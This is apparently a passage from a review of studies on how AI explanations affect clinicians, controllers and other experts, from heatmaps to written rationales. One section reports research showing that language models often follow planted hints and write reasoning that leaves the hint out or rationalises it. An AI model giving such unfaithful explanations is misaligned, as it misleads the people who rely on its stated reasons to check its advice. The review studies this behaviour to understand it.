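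The order of the two phases could account for some or all of this. Every dermatologist first saw the images with the plain AI, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations, about three weeks later on average. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first reading may have affected the second, but cite research showing that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That research was on radiology, and it doesn't rule out gains from practice or from greater care the second time. Giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated such gains from the effect of the explanations. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site, the improvement from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant, though the group was small.

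The main result doesn't separate correct from wrong AI diagnoses, but the eye-tracking part of the study suggests that explanations may have made dermatologists slightly more likely to agree with the AI. They disagreed with it in 109 of 753 readings without explanations and in 95 with them. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the collection the images came from, so slightly more agreement would be enough to raise the dermatologists' scores even if they got no better at spotting its errors. They also looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, and the explanations did not reduce this effort.

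*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the group's earlier study, found no significant gain in accuracy over plain AI. That system displayed every sign it had detected, including doubtful ones, while the newer one displays only the sign it is most confident about. The earlier study also found that more experienced dermatologists gained more from explanations, while the later one found no such relationship, so neither result looks like expertise reversal. The two studies measured experience differently, the first by how dermatologists used the magnifying technique and the second by years in the profession.

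Naming a sign doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful either. The 2025 system's network predicts the diagnosis and the signs as separate outputs from the same analysis of the image, and it doesn't calculate the diagnosis from the signs. The AI could therefore correctly point out a sign of melanoma but have based its diagnosis on something else.

### Reasons for a drug dose

Doctors disagree widely about how much fluid to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, what their peers had prescribed, an AI's recommended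 doses, or the AI's recommendation with a list of the factors that had influenced it most.

The AI's advice changed doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice. When the advice included the list of factors, the change was 85 ml, so the explanation did not add to the AI's influence. The result for vasopressors was similar. Several doctors remarked that the listed factors made little physiological sense, which may be why the list didn't persuade them. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely than those who rated them as useless. There was no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could not show whether the advice improved the doctors' dosing.

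The same group then tested advice that was clearly right or wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. For each of six simulated patients, they chose doses and then saw the AI's recommendation. Four recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

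These physicians did far better against wrong advice than participants in the X-ray experiments, but the explanations may have contributed little. All the physicians saw four explanations at once, including the most important factors and the most influential past cases, so nobody knows how they would have done without them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. There was no clear increase for the explanations, though a study of 19 people could have missed one. The physicians didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often either. Most likely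 they recognised an extreme dose on sight, particularly as they had just chosen their own.

Less obvious errors are harder to catch. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Always following it would have led to the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw less prescriptive advice (42.9%). Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment. If so, replacing plain recommendations with softer guidance, to leave more of the reasoning to the doctor, could make decisions worse.

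### True and false reasons for insulin

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept the AI's advice the same but gave clinicians false explanations for it, which few other studies with clinicians have tried. Eight clinicians recommended insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and a list of the factors behind it, such as earlier blood sugar readings. Three specialists agreed on the reference doses.

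The clinicians' average error fell from 1.14 units alone to 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 when explanations were added. The total improvement was significant, but the second drop was not. All the clinicians completed the three steps in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may also have contributed. The four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate, while the four senior ones became more confident but their accuracy hardly changed.

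For ten cases the researchers shuffled the explanations, so that the list attached effects to the wrong factors, without telling the clinicians. This reduced the benefit of the AI's help, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, and in some cases turned it into harm. Junior clinicians were affected most. This suggests that clinicians do read explanations and that a false one can make good advice less helpful or even harmful. It is an early result, from only eight clinicians and ten cases, and the combined score makes it hard to tell how much worse the doses themselves became.

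The true explanations raise a problem of their own. The researchers chose the effects on the list by minimising

mismatch with the AI's predictions + λ × violations of medical rules

where a larger λ puts more weight on the rules. One patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from six units to three, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original explanation treated this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which is medically wrong. With the rules added, it became a reason to raise the dose. Specialists found the revised explanations much closer to their own thinking: overlap with the factors they considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But if the AI really had treated the rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation was exposing a fault and the revised one hides it. It is as if someone had moved the highlight from the snow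 to the husky's face.

### The case for false reassurance

*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* draws on a 2021 argument by Ghassemi and colleagues about the "false hope" of current approaches to explainable AI in health care. Clinicians take an explanation of one patient's result for the reason behind it, but methods that explain a black box after the fact can't provide such reasons. The explanation can then reassure clinicians without giving them better grounds for accepting the advice. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* makes a similar case about cancer scans, describing the explanations as unstable and insufficiently tested in clinical use. *To explain or not to explain* warns that clinicians may also read an association as a cause. For example, an explanation may list a high white cell count as a factor that raised a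 patient's risk score, but lowering the count wouldn't necessarily lower the risk.

On this view, hospitals should focus on testing how well a system performs. For example, anyone who had checked the accuracy of Jabbour's biased model separately for patients over 80 would have found the fault without a heatmap.

Defenders of heatmaps reply that ordinary performance figures can miss such faults. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes this argument about software that uses photographs to predict which patients will be difficult to intubate. A heatmap that highlights the background instead of the jaw and neck reveals the problem before anyone uses the model on a patient. This is a good argument for giving heatmaps to developers, who can compare hundreds of them. But it doesn't help a doctor who has one heatmap and one patient, which is the situation that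 worries Ghassemi and colleagues.

Others defend explanations on ethical grounds, because patients can't give informed consent and doctors can't answer for their decisions if nobody can say why the AI recommended something. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviews these debates and also finds a middle position, that the need for explanation grows with the stakes and that a region with few specialists might reasonably accept a less explainable system. But the ethical argument depends on the explanation being faithful, since a patient isn't better informed if they consent based on a reason the AI never used.

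Explanations of single outputs mostly failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice in these experiments, which supports one part of the false-reassurance argument. There is much less evidence for the other part, that explanations make clinicians more vulnerable to wrong advice than they would be if given the same advice without an explanation. With heatmaps, the radiologists in the lung lesion experiment overruled slightly fewer errors and Jabbour's participants did slightly better, but neither difference is large enough to rely on. The clearest sign of reassurance without improvement comes from the senior clinicians in the insulin study. But some reassurance was justified, as it was for the radiologists who raised fewer false alarms.

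### From the vignette to the ward

Vignettes and reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images, let researchers give two groups the same advice with and without an explanation. Researchers can also include dangerous advice, which they couldn't do with real patients, and they know the right answer, at least for diagnoses. If an explanation doesn't help clinicians who have time to read it and little else to do, there is little reason to expect it to help on a busy ward.

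A positive result is harder to apply to clinical practice, partly because the experiments use an artificial mix of cases and advice. Half of the images in the 2025 melanoma study were melanomas, whereas most of the lesions a dermatologist sees are harmless. Senoner and colleagues suggest that heatmaps helped less in Jabbour's experiment than in theirs because half of the advice in Jabbour's came from biased models, which could have made clinicians distrust the AI in general. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it used only correct advice, so a doctor who accepted all of it without looking would have got a perfect score.

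Written cases also leave out information that doctors use to judge advice. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* notes that a doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and notice changes in the skin or visible distress. It adds that some participants may have rushed through the questionnaire, though understanding a model takes time. The simulated ward included the examination and the nurse, but it still showed each patient only once. A real doctor can check an hour later whether the blood pressure has responded to the dose, and can learn over several months which kinds of patient the AI gets wrong. Experiments with 16 images or six patients are too short to measure what explanations add to that experience.

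## Experiments with reasons written by language models

A radiologist looking at a heatmap has to work out what the bright patch shows. A written rationale can describe the finding, for example that the boundary between two lobes of the lung has not shifted, which makes pneumonia more likely than a partial collapse. It can also compare diagnoses and include medical facts that aren't in the image, and it reads like the reports she deals with every day.

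Feature attributions and written reasons are also produced differently. A feature attribution method calculates its scores from the model's internal values or by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and nothing in that process checks the text against the computation that produced the diagnosis. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text reasons from chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model takes its own earlier words as input, but it can still omit other influences on the answer.

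### Radiologists and three formats of advice

The 101 US radiologists who took part in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in late 2025 had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Their 20 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis without a list of options to choose from. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

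- 24 worked without AI.
- 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with no explanation or a brief one that mostly repeated the case description.
- 30 saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
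| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Correct diagnosis accepted | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis accepted | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

The last two rows give ranges because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the group with step-by-step reasons was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group given only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group given a ranked list.

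Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The last row of the table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a bare diagnosis. The quality of the reasons also made little difference. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists accepted it 90.8% of the time with correct reasons and 94.0% of the time with incorrect ones. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis themselves and ignored the faulty reasoning, but in that case the reasons didn't help them judge it.

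The result for the ranked list is awkward because the Dutch paediatricians all wanted to see other possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. That can't fully explain the result, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one came second. Radiologists may also have relied too much on the order. The three formats also differed in how many cases they got wrong (four for step-by-step reasons, five for the bare diagnosis and seven for the list), and the list's errors may have been more convincing.

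### How solid the advantage is

On 20 cases, an AI that is right 80% of the time gets one more case right than an AI that is right 75% of the time. If nine in ten radiologists accept the correct diagnosis in that case, and none would have found it otherwise, their average accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percentage points. More than half of the 7.2-point advantage could therefore come from better advice rather than from the reasons.

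The advantage of step-by-step reasons remained after a statistical adjustment for the quality of the advice, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high as with the bare diagnosis. It was not significant on the cases where every format was equally right or wrong. Judging by the percentages and the group sizes, there were only eight such cases out of 20. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with the ranked list. The ranked list did at least as well as the others here, which suggests that its poor overall result came from the cases where GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first.

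Some of the paper's other checks are hard to interpret. After an adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the text gives the same difference, 7.0 points (confidence interval −0.9 to 14.9), both for a comparison with the control group and for step-by-step reasons compared with the bare diagnosis. The numbers make most sense as each group's lead over the control group: 15.1 points for step-by-step reasons, 7.0 for the bare diagnosis and 3.9 for the ranked list. Step-by-step reasons would then be 8.1 points ahead of the bare diagnosis, but the text gives no confidence interval for that difference. Another check adjusted for decision time and text length, and the lead shrank to 2.5 points. That adjustment may be too strict, since including reasons makes a text longer and slower to read.

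The experiment also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from February 2024 that is much weaker than the models available in late 2026. Even so, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, so no format produced synergy. A newer model would probably make fewer errors on such cases, so accepting its advice would be the right choice more often. Its remaining errors might be harder to spot, and the experiment can't show whether step-by-step reasons would help with those.

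### General practitioners and tutors

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied only the layout of the reasons. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each doctor chose among three diagnoses in 40 cases, half with a more reliable version of the AI and half with a less reliable one.

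Accuracy was between 95.5% and 97.3% with every layout, and the differences were not significant. With scores this high, a layout could hardly improve accuracy. Doctors trusted highlighted text most (4.17 out of 5) and tables least (3.02), although they were marginally more accurate with tables. They found decision trees the least demanding. Trees were also the fastest layout with the more reliable AI, at 79 seconds per case, but took 107 seconds with the less reliable AI. The time for tables rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Chu and colleagues think that doctors may have spent the extra time checking the advice. If so, decision trees might lead doctors to check more than tables do, but the accuracy figures don't separate correct advice from wrong advice, so it isn't clear whether the checking caught any errors. The study also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation.

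The tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which mainly means praising effort rather than ability. GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and the researchers arranged for its labels to be right 80% of the time. Participants judged 20 items in each of five conditions: no AI, the label alone, written reasons, highlighted phrases, and both reasons and highlighting.

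| | Tutors, label alone | Tutors, with reasons | Lay people, label alone | Lay people, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 79.4% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 34.0% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased acceptance of both correct and wrong advice. These effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting had no significant effect on acceptance of either. GPT-4 chose the highlighted phrases itself, so they were not feature attribution in the strict sense. Still, the comparison suggests that a written argument persuades people more than highlights on the same text do. Tutors also took longer with written reasons, spending about ten seconds per item compared with six when they saw only the label.

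Tutors overrode correct advice more often than lay people did, and they also caught more of the AI's errors. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, this cost them accuracy. If both groups had kept the acceptance rates they had with the label alone, the tutors would have come out ahead only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time:

0.794r + 0.340(1 − r) > 0.866r + 0.245(1 − r), so r < 0.57

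These tutors' expertise at this task is doubtful. Their average age was 22, both groups had just completed the same short training module on praise, and without AI the tutors were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the lay people. The tutors may have been ready to overrule the AI because they were overconfident in their judgement on this task. An experienced radiologist has better grounds for overruling an AI, because her own reading is usually more reliable.

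### Explaining doubt and splitting the advice

If written reasons persuade people to accept whatever the AI recommends, it might help to have the AI explain why it could be wrong. One of the professional fact-checkers the Copenhagen group interviewed had asked for this. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 208 non-expert online workers. Each judged eight claims with the help of a language model that was right about half of them. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

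| | No reasons | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Participants used both correct and wrong verdicts slightly less when given reasons for uncertainty, but neither kind of reason had a significant effect. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. For example, the model labelled as false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Its explanation cited a fact-check's headline as a reason for more certainty, because the headline contradicted the claim, and also as a reason for less, because it repeated some of the claim's words. This may accurately describe what influenced the model, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the claim is true.

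Participants said they relied on the documents more than on anything else. Of those who saw no reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw reasons. Written reasons therefore replaced some of the checking, although participants did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. They probably opened the documents more often because they were on the same screen. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

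Another way to expose doubt is to show the separate assessments behind a combined one. For example, a doctor using a diagnostic AI that combines an X-ray with blood tests might want to know whether both point to pneumonia. Mishra and colleagues ran an experiment on used-car prices in which half of the participants saw the overall verdict of the AI (GPT-5.1) and also what it concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers.

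The researchers expected disagreement between the two assessments to warn participants, but it had almost no effect. When the assessments disagreed, participants rejected wrong advice 46.2% of the time if they weren't shown the disagreement and 46.7% if they were. Seeing the assessments agree made participants more compliant, raising their acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cutting their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. By design, the AI was equally reliable whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether its advice was correct. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

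The design may make participants look more gullible than they would be in practice. In many real systems, errors are probably more common when data sources disagree, and people who get feedback could learn to treat disagreement as a warning. But a doctor who sees "X-ray: pneumonia" next to "blood tests: pneumonia" may take them for two independent opinions, and she would need to know whether they are independent.

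### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

Researchers test separately, without users, whether a written rationale is faithful. A common method is to ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", and pick out the cases in which the model switches to C. The hint must have influenced those answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

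Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases on average. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. Models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time when it was a professor's opinion and 35.5% of the time when it was a supposed earlier answer of their own.

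These figures describe the model's reasoning text, which users often don't see. A cruder keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Similarly, if a colleague writes "suspected pneumonia" in a referral letter and the AI follows that suggestion, the summary on the doctor's screen may list only signs on the X-ray.

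The percentages depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same cases in a second way raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study had found 39%. The difference is partly due to Young's more explicit hints.

Results for medical questions are less encouraging. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models were right 86% to 92% of the time. When the prompt included a hint with a wrong answer, they gave that answer 74% to 85% of the time. When explaining these wrong answers, Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models almost never did.

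Afolabi and colleagues also deleted the stated reasoning steps one at a time and asked the models again. Only about 10% of deletions changed the answer, and deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the models had added the reasons afterwards. But overlapping reasons could explain part of the result. If fever, cough and a shadow on the X-ray all point to pneumonia, a good doctor would still diagnose pneumonia without the cough. A step can matter even if removing it alone changes nothing, so the 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning contributes as a whole.

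A model can answer correctly and still give an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. This may be because models recall many of the answers they get right and then write reasons to go with them. Similarly, research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on one.

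*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, a technique that might seem too artificial to show much about ordinary use. A model asked in separate prompts whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X may answer "yes" both times and give reasons for each answer.

### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, sort unfaithful reasoning by what a reader can still do with it. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what numbers of that size add up to. Asked how it had done this, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description of the computation was incomplete, but the method is sound, and a reader can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. In a second kind, a model miscalculates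 the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step. The answer is right, and a careful reader can notice that the steps contradict each other. The most harmful kind is the rationalised hint, where the model presents an argument for an answer that it took from a hint.

A rationale can still help an expert because, according to the verification account, she can check a reason whether or not it produced the answer. If the AI writes that the boundary between the lobes has not shifted, a radiologist can look. If it has shifted, she has caught a false statement and has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. A rationale can also remind her of a disease she hadn't considered.

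The radiologist can't find omissions by checking the rationale's statements. They may all be true even if the diagnosis is wrong and the model left out the one finding that is evidence against pneumonia. The radiologist also can't use an unfaithful rationale to predict which patients the AI will get wrong. Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as a record of how the model decided. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, central claims depended on the reasoning being faithful.

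To find out whether referral letters affect its AI's diagnoses, a hospital would do better to rerun the cases without the letters and count how many diagnoses change.

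## Simulator studies with controllers, reactor operators and ship navigators

An air traffic controller who spends ten extra seconds studying an explanation takes her eyes off the other aircraft in her sector, and there may be twenty of them. Human-factors researchers therefore often test explanations as part of the whole job. They put controllers, reactor operators or ship's officers in a simulator, give them the other things they would normally have to watch, and see how the explanation affects the rest of their work. They can also stage failures that would be too dangerous in a real plant.

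Researchers measure workload (the mental effort the job takes) and situation awareness as well as correct decisions. An operator can go half an hour without a mistake while gradually losing track of what the automation is doing, and nobody notices until she has to take over. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, uses Endsley's standard definition of situation awareness. It means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen soon. A controller with good situation awareness sees two aircraft at the same height, understands that they are converging, and expects them to be too close in four minutes.

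Neither situation awareness nor workload is easy to measure. To measure awareness, researchers can pause the simulation and ask questions with known answers, or ask people to rate their own awareness, and the two methods may give different results. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a study in which the questions showed a benefit of transparency but the self-ratings didn't, perhaps because self-ratings measure how confident people are in their awareness. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire that has several scales. In one experiment, a more transparent display raised workload mainly on the physical effort scale, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

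### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen's group at the US Army Research Laboratory turned the idea of situation awareness into a recipe for displays, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. It has three levels, which roughly follow Endsley's perceiving, understanding and projecting:

- Level 1 shows the system's goals and what it is doing or proposing.
- Level 2 adds the reasoning behind this.
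- Level 3 adds the outcome the system expects, and how uncertain that outcome is.

One display built on the model was for a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. It used symbols and colors that a soldier could understand without reading any sentences. A battery symbol showed the robot's status, and a numbered point on the map showed where it was heading (level 1). A clock symbol meant that the robot was giving priority to saving time (level 2). A red box next to the clock meant that it predicted a loss of time, and a pale red border around an event marked uncertainty (level 3).

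The levels are harder to tell apart than they look. Suppose an air traffic system proposes a right turn because two aircraft would otherwise pass three miles apart. The reason for the turn is a projection, so one designer could put it at level 2 and another at level 3. Skraaning and colleagues found such inconsistencies even between displays from the laboratory that developed the model, and found the same information at different levels within a single display. If a study doesn't find the predicted benefit of level 2, it isn't clear whether the model is wrong or the display didn't follow it.

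The test results they collected were mixed too. Performance only sometimes improved from one level to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Skraaning and colleagues call it premature to treat the model as validated, and they want experiments that include a baseline condition. Each level also contains everything in the levels below it, so a gain at level 3 could come from the projection or from having more on the screen. Many of these tests used students or lay people with simulated military vehicles. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in other experiments, transparency usually helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but in some it only made them agree with the advice more often.

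### Advice in a controller's own style

Controllers can solve the same problem safely in different ways. One might turn the faster aircraft behind the slower one, while another might turn both a little. In an earlier project, MUFASA, sixteen controllers received advice on conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. The controllers accepted these replays more often and more quickly than advice that didn't match their own solutions.

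The EU-funded MAHALO project studied whether an explanation could make up for a mismatch. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that 34 controllers took part. The data from two were faulty, so the analysis covers 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian group averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish group 16.5.

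Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever it found a conflict. The proposals came in three kinds. Personal advice imitated the controller's own solutions, group advice imitated those of the whole group, and optimised advice ignored both and looked for a safe route with little deviation. There were also three amounts of explanation:

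- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line plus a diagram marking the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict
- the line, the diagram and a written reason, including the distance at which the two aircraft would pass.

Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic situations, A and B. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice outright.

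Westin and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the amount of explanation, and responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. The kind of advice did matter. Acceptance differed significantly among the nine combinations in three of the four tests (two situations in each country), and the only clear differences between pairs were between optimised and group advice with the same amount of explanation. But the controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with each proposal show that they did not always prefer personal advice.

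| | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Controllers' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, situation A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised above personal and group |
| Italy, situation B | 7.7 | Depended on the amount of explanation |
| Sweden, situation A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, situation B | 10.5 | Personal and group above optimised |

The personal advice may not have been closely tailored to each controller. The researchers had only six solutions per situation, too few to train a model on, so they worked out each controller's habits from the recordings. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction or distance when they met the same conflict again.

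In Italian situation B, agreement with group advice rose as the explanation included more information, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues think the passing distance accounts for much of this. A controller who sees only a line can't easily tell how far apart the system will keep the aircraft. When the screen also shows the distance, she can compare it with her preferred margin.

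To check this, they split the controllers by how close their usual margin was to the one in the optimised advice. With the fullest explanation in situation B, the Italian controllers with similar margins typically left the distance unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles. In Sweden the medians were 1.1 and 3.2 nautical miles. The comparison is rough, because each half had only seven or nine controllers. Seven measures in four tests with three amounts of explanation allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven reached significance, including six with the fullest explanation. In all six, controllers with similar margins responded better, so the effect is probably real.

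On this reading, acceptance fell because the explanation worked. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency should aim at understanding, which won't always bring agreement. The study doesn't establish whether the controllers were right to change the advice. A wider margin might reflect good judgement about what pilots do in practice, or a habit that sends an aircraft on a needless detour. The researchers didn't classify any of the advice as wrong, so their results describe acceptance and can't show whether reliance was appropriate.

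### The solution without the reasons

Hurter and colleagues also gave controllers explanations of proposed routes, and compared experts with students. Their methods section lists 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students about to start work. (The paper's abstract has the two numbers the other way round.)

The advice came from a genetic algorithm. This kind of program starts with many candidate sets of routes, scores them, keeps mostly the best, and varies and recombines those to make the next set. The scores here depended on how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns they needed. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they wanted. The advice came in three displays:

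- The "black box" showed only the proposed routes, with the instructions to give and the smallest distance between aircraft.
- The heatmap added what the algorithm had learned from its other candidates, with green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would meet another.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a series of steps, together with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which the controller could still act.

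All 11 experts preferred the black box, saying it was simpler and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heatmap and one the storyboard. Experts rated the black box as significantly more acceptable than either explanation, and students rated all three displays higher than experts did. A measure of experts' brain activity, however, suggested a slightly more favourable reaction to the storyboard than to the black box, but this difference was not significant.

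This looks like expertise reversal, but the reasons the experts gave suggest another cause. They tended to compare the algorithm's solution with their own, which they assumed was the standard to meet. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers often spread the turns over several flights so that no single flight lost too much time. One controller was reluctant to use any solution that wasn't his own, because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. Explaining the algorithm's search doesn't address that worry. A controller who has worked out a plan herself also knows what she would do next, and she would have to work that out again for a plan she didn't make.

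The experiment doesn't show whether the experts were right to prefer the black box. Participants rated their own performance, and Hurter and colleagues don't report whether the solutions they drew were safer or more efficient with one display than with another. Participants also dealt with one conflict at a time. On a busy shift, controllers would have less time for the extra reading, which supports the experts' choice, but they would also be more likely to miss an error by the algorithm.

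Several participants thought the fuller explanations would be more useful in training and debriefing, when nobody is waiting for an instruction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a system designed on this principle. Instructors and controllers can replay each conflict step by step and see the strategy the agent chose, but the designers think that much detail is an unnecessary burden during routine control. They have not yet tested this, though it fits with the think-aloud sessions run by Procter and colleagues, where controllers who only had to watch and comment could use a display of relevant aircraft to find an agent's faults.

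### Showing the workings of a reactor

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant is small and local. A controller holds a temperature or pressure steady, an interlock blocks unsafe actions, and a program switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order. Such devices can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak and a controller opens the inlet valve further, the water level stays normal and the operator sees nothing wrong.

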